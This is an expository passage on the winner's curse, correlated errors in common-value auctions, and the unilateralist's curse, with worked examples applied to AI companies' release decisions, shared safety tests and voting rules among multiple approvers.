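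Bidders can also choose between sources of information about the same common value. In *Signal Structure and Strategic Information Acquisition*, Brinkman, Wellman and Page model bidders who know which signals their rivals have chosen and must decide whether to observe the same ones. They find that the dependence between the available signals affects the outcome.

An AI company deciding whether to release a system has weaker reasons to seek independent evidence than a bidder in a second-price auction. The company does not pay a price set by a rival's bid, so having a different estimate from its rivals does not save it money. Reusing an existing safety test is still cheaper than designing a new one, so unless the company cares enough about accuracy to pay for a separate test, its errors may become more correlated with other companies' errors than a bidder's would with other bidders'.

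### Two kinds of published safety evaluation

Suppose an outside evaluator publishes an estimate of V, the net value of releasing a system. The evaluator may have investigated the system independently, so that its error is unrelated to C, the error the companies share. Or it may have used the same tests as the companies, so that its estimate also contains C.

To see how much this matters in the working model, suppose that the true values and each company's total error both have a standard deviation of $20 million, and that half of the error variance is shared. The evaluator's estimate is as accurate as a company's, whether or not it repeats the shared error, C. If it does, half of its error variance comes from C and the rest is its own. The table also includes an evaluator that studies the tests instead of the system and publishes C exactly, as in Jewitt's example of the borrowed instrument.

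The first three columns of figures describe a company's best estimate of V, given its own reading and whatever the evaluator publishes. The gap and the error are standard deviations. The last column is the average price if two such companies bid in a second-price auction for a prize worth $100 million on average.

| What the evaluator publishes | Fraction of C left in a company's estimate | Gap between two companies | Error of a company's estimate | Average price |
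|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | $10.0m | $14.1m | $95.4m |
| An estimate with independent error | 33% | $6.7m | $11.5m | $96.8m |
| An estimate that repeats C | 57% | $5.7m | $13.1m | $96.8m |
| The shared error C | 0% | $13.3m | $11.5m | $93.6m |

The independent evaluation reduces the effect of the shared error from half of C to a third of C. The repeated evaluation increases it to 57% of C, even though the companies know exactly what they are reading. They correctly move further from their prior after a second favourable reading, which takes them further towards W. Their overall error still falls slightly because the evaluation helps average out their own errors.

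The repeated evaluation brings the companies' estimates closer together than the independent one does, although it is less useful. Publishing C makes the estimates as accurate as the independent evaluation does, but moves them further apart because each company can now rely more on its own reading. Whether an evaluation brings companies into agreement is therefore a poor guide to how much they learned from it.

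The price is also a poor guide to how accurate the companies' estimates are. In this example the seller gains $1.4 million from either kind of estimate and loses $1.8 million when the evaluator publishes C. The winner's average profit is $100 million minus the price, so it falls to $3.2 million with the independent evaluation and rises to $6.4 million when C is published. A company's estimate is equally accurate in both cases, and the difference in profit again comes from how much of its information is private.

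The repeated evaluation is more dangerous if companies mistake it for an independent one. A company that makes this mistake believes the error of its estimate has fallen to $11.5 million, when it is actually $13.3 million. With ten such evaluations, it believes the error is $5.8 million, when it is actually $13.6 million. As the number of evaluations grows, the believed error falls towards zero while the actual error rises back towards $14.1 million, its value before anyone published anything.

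A regulator that wants better release decisions should therefore ask how an evaluation could be wrong before asking how many evaluations there are. It is an empirical question whether evaluators of AI systems make independent errors or repeat the companies' errors, and whether people discount repeated information correctly.

### Checking reports against each other

An evaluator's report is public, but much of what a company knows about its own system is not, and the company may prefer to keep unfavourable results private. Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, show how a seller can extract such private information when bidders have information about one another. The seller can often earn as much as if it knew what each bidder was willing to pay. It does this with lotteries designed to work like side bets on what the other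 bidders will report.

The surveys described earlier, which read "high" or "low", illustrate the idea. If a company's survey reads "high", the probability that its rival's also reads "high" is 0.68. If its own reads "low", that probability falls to 0.32. The seller asks both companies for their readings and attaches a bet to each report. A company that reports "high" receives $16 million if its rival also reports "high" and pays $34 million if its rival reports "low". The bet for a report of "low" is the mirror image.

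If its rival reports honestly, a company that also reports honestly wins $16 million on the bet 68% of the time and loses $34 million the other 32%, so it breaks even on average. A company that reports the opposite of its reading wins the bet only 32% of the time and loses $18 million on average. It will therefore tell the truth if misleading the seller would gain it less than $18 million. Once the seller knows both readings, it can charge the winning bidder the tract's full expected value, which leaves the companies with no profit from their private information.

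The bets work only because the readings are correlated. If they were independent, a company could learn nothing about its rival's reading from its own, and the same bet would be equally attractive to honest and dishonest companies. If the correlation is weak, the stakes have to be very large. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 instead of 0.68 and 0.32, deterring a lie worth $10 million would require a bet in which the difference between winning and losing is about $500 million.

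Few real sellers could enforce such bets. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, notes an earlier finding that full extraction fails if bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability. He proves that it also fails if payments depend only on the bids, as they do in most common auctions. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, question how general the result is even in theory, because its generality depends on which sets of beliefs one allows, particularly on whether a bidder's beliefs about its rivals reveal its own preferences.

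A regulator that used such bets to elicit AI companies' risk estimates would face a further problem even if every company reported honestly. Suppose the surveys respond to salt instead of oil. The probabilities of agreement are the same as before, so the bets work just as well, and both companies truthfully report readings unrelated to the oil. The regulator would obtain the companies' private information, including the error they share.

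The bets also discourage companies from finding the error. Suppose one company switches to a survey that responds to oil and is right 80% of the time, while its rival keeps using the one that detects salt. Their readings now agree only half the time, so the company with the better survey loses $9 million on average, whatever it reports. It can break even only by returning to the survey that detects salt. Two companies could do better still by ignoring their surveys and always reporting "high", which would earn each $16 million every time.

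Comparing each report with an independent evaluator's reading instead of the other company's would reverse these incentives. If the evaluator's survey responds to oil and is also right 80% of the time, then on average the company with the better survey breaks even on the same bet, and the company that detects salt loses $9 million.

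## Whether bidders correct for the curse and for correlation

The theory assumes that bidders correct properly for the winner's curse and for any error they share with their rivals. In laboratory auctions, many people fail to correct for the curse, and experiments outside auctions suggest that many would also fail to correct for shared error. Oil companies seem to have corrected for the curse fairly well.

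### Small and large groups in the laboratory

An experimenter who sets the value of the prize knows exactly how much each bidder overestimates it. Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, ran first-price auctions for cash. Each bidder's signal was equally likely to fall anywhere within a fixed distance, ε, of the true value. On average, the highest of n signals exceeds the true value by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1), which is $12 with four bidders and $15 with seven if ε is $20.

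As in Crawford and Iriberri's example, equilibrium bidders subtract about ε from their signals, however many rivals they have. If ε is $20, the winner earns $8 on average in a group of four and $5 in a group of seven. If everyone instead subtracts $14 out of habit, the winner on average earns $2 in the group of four but loses $1 in the group of seven. People could therefore do well in small auctions without understanding the winner's curse.

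Kagel and Levin's results fit this pattern. Bidding was close to equilibrium in groups of three or four, but in groups of six or seven the winners lost money on average. The larger groups bid more aggressively, which would have been right in a private-value auction, but in this auction the equilibrium bid does not rise with the number of bidders. Kagel and Levin conclude that experienced bidders responded to the strategic side of the auction but not to what winning implied about the item's value.

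Kagel and Levin also tested the effect of having the seller announce the lowest signal in the group. This raised the seller's revenue when bidders were avoiding the winner's curse, as the linkage principle predicts, but lowered it when they were not. Suppose ε is $20 and a bidder has a signal of $120. If the seller announces that the lowest signal is $90, the item cannot be worth more than $110. A bidder who had estimated the item's value at $120 now has to lower the bid, while one who had already assumed that the other signals were lower has much less to correct.

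A seller facing inexperienced bidders may therefore lose money by publishing an honest appraisal. The appraisal is more valuable to these bidders than the theory suggests, because it corrects a mistake the theory assumes they do not make.

### A simpler auction with two bidders

Avery and Kagel (1997), in *Second-Price Auctions with Asymmetric Payoffs*, used an auction in which the equilibrium bid is easy to calculate. Each of two bidders sees a number drawn independently and uniformly between $1 and $4, and the item is worth the sum of the two numbers. If your number is x, a tie implies that your rival's number is also x, so the equilibrium bid is 2x.

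With this rule, neither bidder regrets the result. If your number is $3 and your rival's is $2, you pay $4 for an item worth $5, and your rival would have had to pay $6 to win it. Since winners never lose money in equilibrium, Avery and Kagel can rule out attitudes to risk and the knowledge that the experimenter will absorb large losses, two common explanations for bids above the equilibrium.

A bidder who ignores what winning implies would expect the other number to be $2.50, its average, and bid x + 2.5. Avery and Kagel ran the auction with 23 inexperienced subjects over 18 rounds and with 14 experienced subjects over 24 rounds. The estimated bids were 1.13x + 2.64 for inexperienced subjects and 1.34x + 1.99 for experienced ones.

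| Bidder's own number | Equilibrium bid | Bid ignoring what winning implies | Inexperienced subjects | Experienced subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $3.00 | $4.00 | $4.34 | $4.00 |
| $2.50 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.47 | $5.34 |
| $3.50 | $7.00 | $6.00 | $6.60 | $6.68 |

Subjects with low numbers bid far too much, and those with high numbers bid slightly too little. If both bidders followed the inexperienced subjects' line exactly, the average price would be $4.90 for an item worth $5 on average. They would share an average profit of 10 cents, compared with $1 in equilibrium. On the experienced subjects' line they would share 33 cents, so experience helped, but they would still earn only about a third of the equilibrium profit.

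In other sessions, one bidder received an extra $1 for winning, and both bidders knew this. In equilibrium, the advantaged bidder always wins, however small the advantage. At any bid where the two might tie, either the advantaged bidder would gain by bidding more or the disadvantaged bidder would gain by bidding less, so the disadvantaged bidder keeps bidding less. In the experiment, the advantaged bidders won only 62% to 71% of the time. The disadvantaged bidders cut their bids by much less than the theory predicts and lost money on average.

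### Cursed equilibrium

In 2005 the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed a model of this mistake, which they called cursed equilibrium. Cursed bidders correctly predict how often rivals will make each bid and estimate the item's value from their own signals. But they treat rivals' bids as unrelated to the item's value, as if a low bid contained no information about it.

A parameter χ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly a bidder makes this mistake. In a second-price auction the bid is

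(1 − χ) v(x,x) + χ E[V | x]

where v(x,x) is the ordinary equilibrium bid and E[V | x] is the item's expected value given only the bidder's own signal. In the earlier example of five oil companies with independent errors, where tracts are worth $100 million on average, a company with an estimate of $120 million should bid $104.9 million. A fully cursed company bids $110 million, and would bid the same against nine rivals, when the right bid is $98.3 million.

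Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, compare this model with Avery and Kagel's estimates. The estimates for inexperienced subjects are statistically compatible with the fully cursed bid of x + 2.5 (p = 0.21) but not with the equilibrium bid of 2x. Experienced subjects' bids fit neither rule but are closer to the cursed one.

Cursedness cannot be the whole explanation, because the predicted bid at x = $2.50 is exactly $5 for every value of χ, and the subjects' estimated bids there were 34 to 47 cents higher. People also overbid in second-price auctions with private values, where winning reveals nothing about what the item is worth to them. In a 1993 experiment by Kagel and Levin, 67% of bids in these auctions were above the bidder's value and only 6% were below it (cited in Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*).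 The same tendency may explain some of the overbidding in common-value auctions.

An experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman separates cursedness from a general taste for winning. A buyer makes one offer for a company that is worth v to its owner and 1.5v to the buyer. Only the owner knows v, and the owner accepts any offer of at least v. A higher offer therefore wins a better company on average, but a cursed buyer overlooks this. This mistake can make the offer too high or too low, depending on the range of v.

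| Range of v | Best offer | Fully cursed offer |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 to $6.00 | $3.00 | $3.56 |
| $1.00 to $3.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $0.50 to $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.81 |

Cohen and Li report that buyers offered too much in the first case and too little in the third, and that both errors were larger than under the fully cursed prediction. In the second case, their offers were broadly in line with the common prediction. A taste for winning would not explain the low offers in the third case, because it would raise offers in all three.

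People seem to struggle with reasoning about an event that has not happened yet, rather than with understanding other people. Gary Charness and Dan Levin replaced the owner with a card that the buyer turned over, and buyers still offered too much. The mistake largely disappeared in a simpler version that presented the offers as a choice between lotteries. In a 2025 experiment, subjects bid against computers that copied the subjects' own past bids, and the results were again evidence against the idea that people simply hold false beliefs about how their rivals bid.

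### Cursedness without equilibrium

Cursed equilibrium assumes that bidders know how often their rivals make each bid. Bidders would presumably need experience to know this, yet the model also assumes that experience has not taught them to stop losing money. Cohen and Li therefore drop the first assumption. They start with every possible bid and repeatedly remove those that a cursed bidder would not choose against any pattern of the remaining rival bids. They call the surviving bids cursed-rationalizable.

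In Avery and Kagel's auction, this procedure on its own removes nothing, because a bidder who is certain to lose has no reason to prefer one losing bid to another. Cohen and Li add the requirement that bidders initially give every rival bid some chance. A fully cursed bidder with the number x thinks the item is worth x + 2.5 whatever the rival does, so x + 2.5 is the only bid that is never worse than another, and one round of removal leaves only that bid. For bidders who reason correctly, the same procedure leaves every bid from x + 1 to x + 4.

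Bidders could fall for the winner's curse in their first auction without knowing anything about how others bid. The mistake therefore does not depend on a settled pattern of play, which matters for situations that occur only once. Cohen and Li acknowledge that the experiments they re-examine cannot distinguish their theory from cursed equilibrium, since both make the same predictions for them.

Experience in a related setting may not help much either. In a 1989 experiment by Douglas Dyer, Kagel and Levin, managers of construction firms did no better than students. They may have relied on rules of thumb from their trade that they did not know how to apply in the laboratory. Dyer and colleagues concluded that the curse is "likely to be strongest in the start-up phase of a market", or where bidders come and go too often to learn. According to Cohen and Li, it fades only among bidders with a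 lot of experience with the same kind of auction.

People correct for the curse better when they can see what others have done. Suppose a trade is equally likely to cost you $1 million or earn you $3 million. The other party knows which, and their gain is your loss, so they will agree only if you would lose. If you both must decide at the same time, a cursed player accepts because the average outcome is a gain of $1 million. If you see the other party agree first, you are much more likely to realize that you would lose. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Cohen and Li, 2022) models players who learn from actions they observe but not from ones they have to imagine. The model fits earlier experiments in which open auctions produced less of the winner's curse than sealed bids.

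### Oil companies in the field

Data from real auctions seldom settle whether bidders suffer from the curse, because researchers usually cannot observe what the item was worth and can often explain high bids in other ways. Kagel gives the example of a 1987 study by Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, which found that companies lost money on average in early offshore lease sales with seven or more bidders. The winner's curse is one possible cause. But companies did not know how many rivals would bid, so those that faced more than they expected may have shaded their bids too little without making a mistake.

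Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) had better evidence in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*. They studied US offshore leases sold between 1954 and 1970 in areas where nobody had yet drilled, and used later data on each tract to estimate its actual value.

Their main test uses the first-price equilibrium condition, under which the gain from a slightly higher bid equals its cost. The value of the tract in a tie must then equal

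bid + (chance of winning) / (increase in that chance per extra dollar bid)

In the earlier example, the bid was $99.0 million and the second term $17.2 million, so the tract would have to be worth $116.2 million in a tie. Researchers can estimate the chances of winning from the bids alone. Hendricks and colleagues could then check the implied value against the actual value of tracts where the highest rival bid was close to the company's own.

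They ran the test separately for tracts with more than six potential bidders and tracts with six or fewer. A potential bidder was a company that had shown interest in the area, whether or not it bid on that tract. On the more competitive tracts, they could not reject equilibrium bidding. On the less competitive ones, they found some overbidding, which they attributed to companies overestimating the tracts' value. They rejected a model in which companies ignored the information from winning. Companies also bid less aggressively where there was more competition, the opposite of what Kagel and Levin's subjects did.

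These companies shared much of their evidence. Typically, six companies split the $12 million cost of one seismic survey covering about 50 blocks, often without knowing who the other five were. Each company interpreted the data itself, and the interpretations varied so much that the companies focused on different tracts. Before bidding, a company usually spent another $500,000 to $1 million on data about the tracts it liked. In the working model's terms, the survey was a possible source of shared error, while the interpretations and extra data added own error.

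Hendricks and colleagues did not try to measure how well companies allowed for errors in the shared survey. Their model treats the companies' signals as independent once a tract's value is fixed. If a company failed to allow for the shared errors, its bids might not have matched the tracts' eventual values, but the test would not have identified the cause.

### Why the field and the laboratory may differ

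Oil companies had advantages over laboratory subjects. They bid on hundreds of tracts, found out what many of them contained and could hire engineers to study their mistakes, as Atlantic Refining did. A company that kept overbidding would eventually run short of money and buy less, leaving more of the market to its careful rivals. A student who bids in a few dozen auctions has less time to learn, and the experiment ends before the worst bidders drop out.

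Kagel and Levin knew the true value in every experimental auction, but Hendricks and colleagues had to estimate it, and an imprecise test may fail to reject equilibrium even if companies make moderate mistakes. Averages over many companies can also hide a few that overbid badly. The field evidence is therefore stronger evidence that oil companies didn't ignore the curse altogether than that they corrected for it exactly.

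An AI company deciding whether to release a new kind of system has some of an oil company's resources, but its experience is closer to a student bidder's. It makes few such decisions, each about a different system, and may not learn for years whether it estimated the harm correctly.

### Language models as bidders

Shah and colleagues ran similar auctions with language models instead of people. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the reasoning model GPT-5-mini and a small open model, Llama-3-8B. In the prompt, they explained the rules and told each model that its signal was the item's true value, which was the same for every bidder, plus random noise. They asked the model to maximise its expected profit, write a short plan and then bid, but did not mention the winner's curse.

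For GPT-4o, they varied the number of bidders from four to seven.

| Number of bidders | First-price: winner's average profit | First-price: winners who made a profit | Second-price: winner's average profit | Second-price: winners who made a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

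As with people, larger groups did worse, and GPT-4o lost more under the first-price rule. In separate auctions with three bidders, all five models deviated further from the benchmark under the first-price rule than under the second-price rule. GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly in sealed-bid auctions with private values but still made substantial errors when the value was common, so a model that can calculate a best bid can still fail to allow for the fact that the winner's estimate was probably too high.

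The size of GPT-4o's losses suggests that it also neglected its prior knowledge of the item's value, in addition to the implications of winning. In the study's standard common-value setting, the prompt gives a range of $20 to $29 for the true value, while the noise can be as large as $20 in either direction. Any signal between $9 and $40 is therefore uninformative and leaves the item's expected value at $24.50. If the auctions in the table used the same range, an average loss of $5.55 means that the winning bid averaged about $30, which is more than the item could be worth. A cursed bidder who remembered the range would never bid that much.

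Shah and colleagues warn against using such results to predict the size of human mistakes. They also cite Kagel and Levin for human losses of $1.68 with four bidders, which is hard to reconcile with Kagel and Levin's own conclusion that groups of three or four bid close to equilibrium. In private-value second-price auctions, most of the models that made errors tended to bid too little, whereas people bid too much. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may bid differently.

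Every bidder in an auction was a copy of the same model. The noise in their signals was independent, but any flaw in how the model reasoned about those signals affected all of them.

### Counting shared evidence more than once

None of these auction experiments varied the correlation between bidders' errors, so they do not show whether people allow for it. The best-known evidence comes from *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), in which the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann gave subjects the simpler task of estimating an unknown number from several reports, some of which drew on the same source.

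Four computers, A to D, each produce an independent and equally reliable estimate. The subject sees A's estimate directly. Three intermediaries then report the average of A and B, of A and C, and of A and D. The subject knows all this, so can recover B's estimate by doubling the first intermediary's report and subtracting A's estimate.

Suppose computer A estimates 180 and the other three estimate 100, 80 and 80, for an average of 110. The subject sees 180, 140, 130 and 130. Someone who averages these reports gets 145, because A's estimate is part of all four and gets a weight of five-eighths instead of a quarter. Enke and Zimmermann found that many subjects made this mistake, which is called correlation neglect, while others came close to the right answer. Most had the mathematical skill to solve the problem. Subjects did much better when the experimenters drew their attention to the correlation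 and to the independent estimates behind the reports.

A bidder who shares evidence with rivals faces a harder problem than Enke and Zimmermann's subjects, who knew exactly how the reports overlapped and could remove the overlap completely. The bidder cannot remove a shared error and can only allow for it by moving their estimate closer to the prior average. If many people miss an overlap that has been explained to them, they may well also miss one they have to discover themselves.

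A cursed bidder ignores what winning would reveal about the other estimates, whereas a bidder with correlation neglect takes those estimates into account but treats their errors as independent. The table shows what each bidder would bid in a second-price auction with five companies, an estimate of $120 million and the same prior as before.

| Fraction of error variance shared (ρ) | Correct bid | Fully cursed bid | Bid with correlation neglect |
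|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $104.9m | $110.0m | $104.9m |
| 0.5 | $106.3m | $110.0m | $104.9m |
| 0.8 | $107.4m | $110.0m | $104.9m |
| 1 | $110.0m | $110.0m | $104.9m |

Cursedness is most harmful when errors are independent and harmless when all error is shared, because winning then reveals nothing. Correlation neglect follows the opposite pattern, and here it makes the company overcorrect for selection and bid too little.

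The two mistakes also differ in how easily bidders can discover them. A cursed bidder loses money on average against several rivals with independent errors, and may eventually notice. Correlation neglect makes people overreact to both good and bad evidence, so the effects can partly cancel out over many decisions. If a company and its rivals all neglect the same shared error, the company will see nothing unusual when it compares its results with theirs.

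If the five companies publish their estimates before bidding, none of them has to imagine what winning would reveal, but a company that neglects correlation will still misread the estimates. In the earlier example where they averaged $130 million and half of the error variance was shared, it would value the tract at $125 million instead of $118.8 million. Similarly, if AI companies published their risk estimates before any of them released a system, the most optimistic company would find out that it was the most optimistic, but it could still treat the others' estimates as independent support even though they relied on the same test.

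## Deciding whether to act when estimates are correlated

A company bidding for a tract can choose how much to offer, but a company deciding whether to release an AI system can only go ahead or hold back. If one company goes ahead, the others may gain little by holding back. The most optimistic estimate can decide the outcome, as in an auction, but here a company would correct for this by setting a threshold that its estimate must exceed before it acts.

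### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, reportedly saying that they "could do little harm". Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a general problem with actions that any one of several parties can take alone.

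In their model, n parties consider an action whose value, V, is the same whoever takes it. Each party cares only about the common good and acts if its estimate of V is above zero. Its estimate is V plus an independent error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance that at least one party takes a harmful action is

1 − F(−V)ⁿ

Suppose V is −1 and the parties' errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. Each party has a 15.9% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one does is about 50% with four parties, 58% with five and 97% with twenty, even though none of them is selfish or biased.

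Bostrom and colleagues say that this problem and the winner's curse have "the same basic structure", because in both, the highest of several estimates decides the outcome. But a bidder wants to buy only if the purchase benefits the bidder, while the parties here want to act only if the action benefits everyone.

The problem reverses when any one party can block an action, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. The party with the lowest estimate of the action's value then determines the outcome, so too few beneficial actions go ahead.

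### A threshold that rises with the number of parties

Each party can do the equivalent of shading a bid by asking what the action would be worth if its own decision determined whether the action was taken. Its decision determines this only if all the others hold back, which suggests that their estimates were lower.

Bostrom and colleagues work out the best threshold for acting when V has a prior mean of 0 and both V and the errors have a variance of 1. A single party should act on any estimate above 0. The threshold for each party rises to 0.54 when two parties can act and to 1 when four can. The same method gives a threshold of 1.13 for five parties.

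The threshold is 0.54 because a party with exactly that estimate has an expected value of zero from acting when the other party is holding back. The other party's estimate is then below 0.54 and averages −0.54, so the two estimates cancel. For a party with a higher estimate, the expected value of acting is positive.

When the evidence is a yes or no, the parties can't raise a threshold, but they can act on a yes only some of the time. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), gives an example in which each party sees a red or green light that is right 75% of the time. If good and bad actions are equally likely and equally important, five parties with independent lights should each act on a green light only 43% of the time. If they all see the same light, they should act whenever it is green.

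The thresholds of 0.54 and 1 assume independent errors. According to the working paper, real parties probably have "non-independent information", but including it would make the model far more complex. The simplest kind of dependence, an error that all the parties share, adds only one parameter to the model, the error correlation ρ.

### One mistaken party or five

Suppose again that five parties consider an action with a value of −1, that each acts if its estimate is above 0, and that each party's total error has a variance of 1. Each still has a 15.9% chance of wrongly going ahead, whatever ρ is, but because their errors are correlated, the parties tend to make this mistake together.

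| Fraction of error variance shared (ρ) | Chance that someone acts | Chance that all five act | Average number acting, if anyone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 0.01% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 1.5% | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 30.5% | 5.3% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 5.0 |

If the first party to act does all the damage, only the chance that at least one party acts matters, and correlation helps by lowering that chance. Publishing instructions for a weapon is an example, since a second publication would add little harm.

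If each party that acts adds the same amount of damage, correlation doesn't change the expected total, because the average number of parties acting is 0.79 at every ρ. If each additional party adds more damage than the last, correlation increases the expected total. This might happen if several AI companies released dangerous systems at once and the people responding to the first accident had no capacity left for a second.

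The chance that all five act also matters when a party that holds back could limit the damage, perhaps by warning the others or explaining what they missed. If errors are independent, at least one party nearly always holds back, but at ρ = 0.8, all five act in 17% of the cases where any of them does.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, find the same reversal in their study of AI systems that act on beliefs about their teammates. They consider two beliefs that are each wrong 20% of the time. If either mistake is enough to cause a failure, the failure rate falls from 36% when the errors are independent to 20% when they always occur together. If failure requires both mistakes, the same change raises the rate from 4% to 20%.

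Correlation can also affect who acts first. *Correlated Information Reduces Accuracy of Pioneering Decision-Makers* (2023) models agents that collect evidence until they are confident enough to decide. If one agent is heading for the wrong decision, its private evidence and the shared evidence probably both point the wrong way. The other agents' private evidence then probably contradicts the shared evidence, which slows them down. An agent is therefore more likely to decide first if it is wrong than if it is right.

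### The best threshold when errors are shared

A party that shares error with the others should act if the expected value of V, assuming that everyone else holds back, is positive. In the working model, this means

m + β(E[W | the others hold back] − m) > 0

where m is the prior mean, W is the pooled estimate and β is the fraction of the gap between W and m that the party should attribute to V. The table gives the best threshold when V and the total error each have a variance of 1.

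| ρ | Two parties, prior mean 0 | Five parties, prior mean 0 | Five parties, prior mean −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 1.13 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 1.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each threshold in the last row is the one a single party with the same prior would use. As in the auctions, parties with identical estimates learn nothing from one another, so the number of parties doesn't affect the threshold.

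With a prior mean of 0, the threshold falls steadily as correlation rises. The parties should also move their estimates towards the prior mean to allow for the shared error, but this never changes the decision because it never changes an estimate's sign.

With a prior mean of −1, the allowance for shared error changes decisions. A party should act only if its expected value of W is above 0 when ρ is 0, above 0.5 when ρ is 0.5 and above 1 when ρ is 1. As ρ rises, this requirement becomes stricter but the correction for selection shrinks, so the threshold for the party's own estimate barely falls until ρ is high.

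A single party's threshold is −mσ²/τ², where m is the prior mean of V, τ² is the variance of V, and σ² is the variance of the party's total error. If m is −1 and the two variances start out equal, doubling the error variance raises the threshold from 1 to 2. An AI company that relies on the same tests as everyone else should therefore base its threshold on how dangerous such systems usually are and how unreliable the tests are, and much less on the number of other companies.

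### Requiring more than one approval

Instead of changing their thresholds, the companies could agree that nobody acts without the approval of at least k of the n companies. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analyse what correlation does to such rules. At least k companies approve exactly when the kth-highest estimate is above the threshold. In the working model, that estimate is

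V + C + e₍ₖ₎

where C is the shared error and e₍ₖ₎ is the kth-highest of the companies' own errors. Changing k changes which company's own error matters but has no effect on C. Li and Hai call the shared term "undiversifiable" and the other "diversifiable".

With five companies and independent errors, requiring unanimity instead of letting any one company act lowers the deciding estimate by an average of 2.33 standard deviations. The average reduction falls to 1.04 standard deviations at an error correlation of ρ = 0.8, and to zero at ρ = 1.

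Requiring unanimity is good at stopping harmful actions because one company that judges correctly can block them. An action with V = −1 passes 0.01% of the time when the companies' errors are independent, but 5.3% of the time at ρ = 0.8. Letting any one company act is good at securing beneficial actions, but correlation weakens this rule by the same amount. When V = +1, the chance that all five companies wrongly hold back also rises from 0.01% to 5.3%.

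A majority rule is equally likely to make either mistake. The chance of each is 3.1% at ρ = 0, 10.6% at 0.5, 14.0% at 0.8 and 15.9% at 1. Li and Hai prove in general that correlation weakens the protection that unanimity and the any-one rule provide. For majority voting, they prove that a small amount of correlation does harm, and in 2,700 numerical tests they found no case where more correlation reduced the expected loss.

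Adding voters to a majority does not remove the shared error. Condorcet's jury theorem states that a majority of independent voters who are each right more than half the time approaches certainty as the group grows. With correlated errors, Li and Hai show that the majority's error rate instead approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where p is the accuracy of one voter. In this example p is 84.1%, so even an unlimited number of companies would be wrong 7.9% of the time at ρ = 0.5 and 13.2% at ρ = 0.8. With only five companies at ρ = 0.8, the majority is wrong 14.0% of the time, so additional voters would hardly help.

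Even when estimates are correlated, adding parties increases the risk if any one of them can act alone. At ρ = 0.8, the chance that someone takes the harmful action rises from 30.5% with five parties to 43% with twenty.

Li and Hai also show that the worse it is to approve a bad proposal, the more approvals a group should require. But when the companies share nearly all their error, requiring more approvals changes little, and they would do better to require a higher estimate from each company. At ρ = 1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of the harmful action from 15.9% to 2.3% under any voting rule, although it also blocks more beneficial actions.

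### What unanimous approval implies

Correlation also changes how much an observer can learn from a vote. Suppose an action is worth either +1 or −1 and all five companies approve it. If their errors are independent, unanimous approval is about 4,200 times as likely when the action is worth +1 as when it is worth −1. That ratio falls to 39 at ρ = 0.5, 13 at ρ = 0.8 and 5.3 at ρ = 1, where five approvals provide exactly as much evidence as one.

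Unanimous approval may be weaker evidence than approval with one dissenter. Li and Hai give an example with nine voters who each approve 75% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones. If their errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, nine approvals can be weaker evidence that a proposal is good than eight approvals and one rejection. A safety test that overlooked one kind of danger could produce this pattern, because every company that used the test might approve a system with that danger. If the companies' errors were independent, at least one company would usually object.

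Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time will split, with at least two on each side, on about 61% of questions. If a real panel splits much less often, its members may be making the same mistakes, or the questions may just be easy.

### Testing the cures against shared error

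Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which parties reduce their chance of acting alone until the group no longer acts too often. They suggest that parties could share their information and reasoning, adjust their estimates, or defer to the group even if they privately disagree.

The next table compares how much value these cures obtain, assuming five parties, a prior mean of 0 and variances of 1. Each figure is the group's average gain as a percentage of the average gain of a party with perfect knowledge, which would take every beneficial action and no harmful ones.

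| How the group decides | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone acts on an estimate above 0 | 53% | 63% | 68% | 71% |
| One chosen party decides for everyone | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Anyone acts on an estimate above the best threshold | 83% | 76% | 73% | 71% |
| Majority vote | 88% | 78% | 73% | 71% |
| The parties average their estimates | 91% | 79% | 74% | 71% |

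When the parties' errors are independent, all the cures work well. As correlation rises, the curse does less damage, but the cures also help less, because they work by correcting or averaging out errors the parties don't share. At ρ = 1, none of the cures does better than a single party deciding alone.

A group that assumes its errors are independent can also be too cautious. If the five parties share all their error but use the threshold of 1.13, they obtain only 51%, slightly less than parties with independent errors obtain with no correction.

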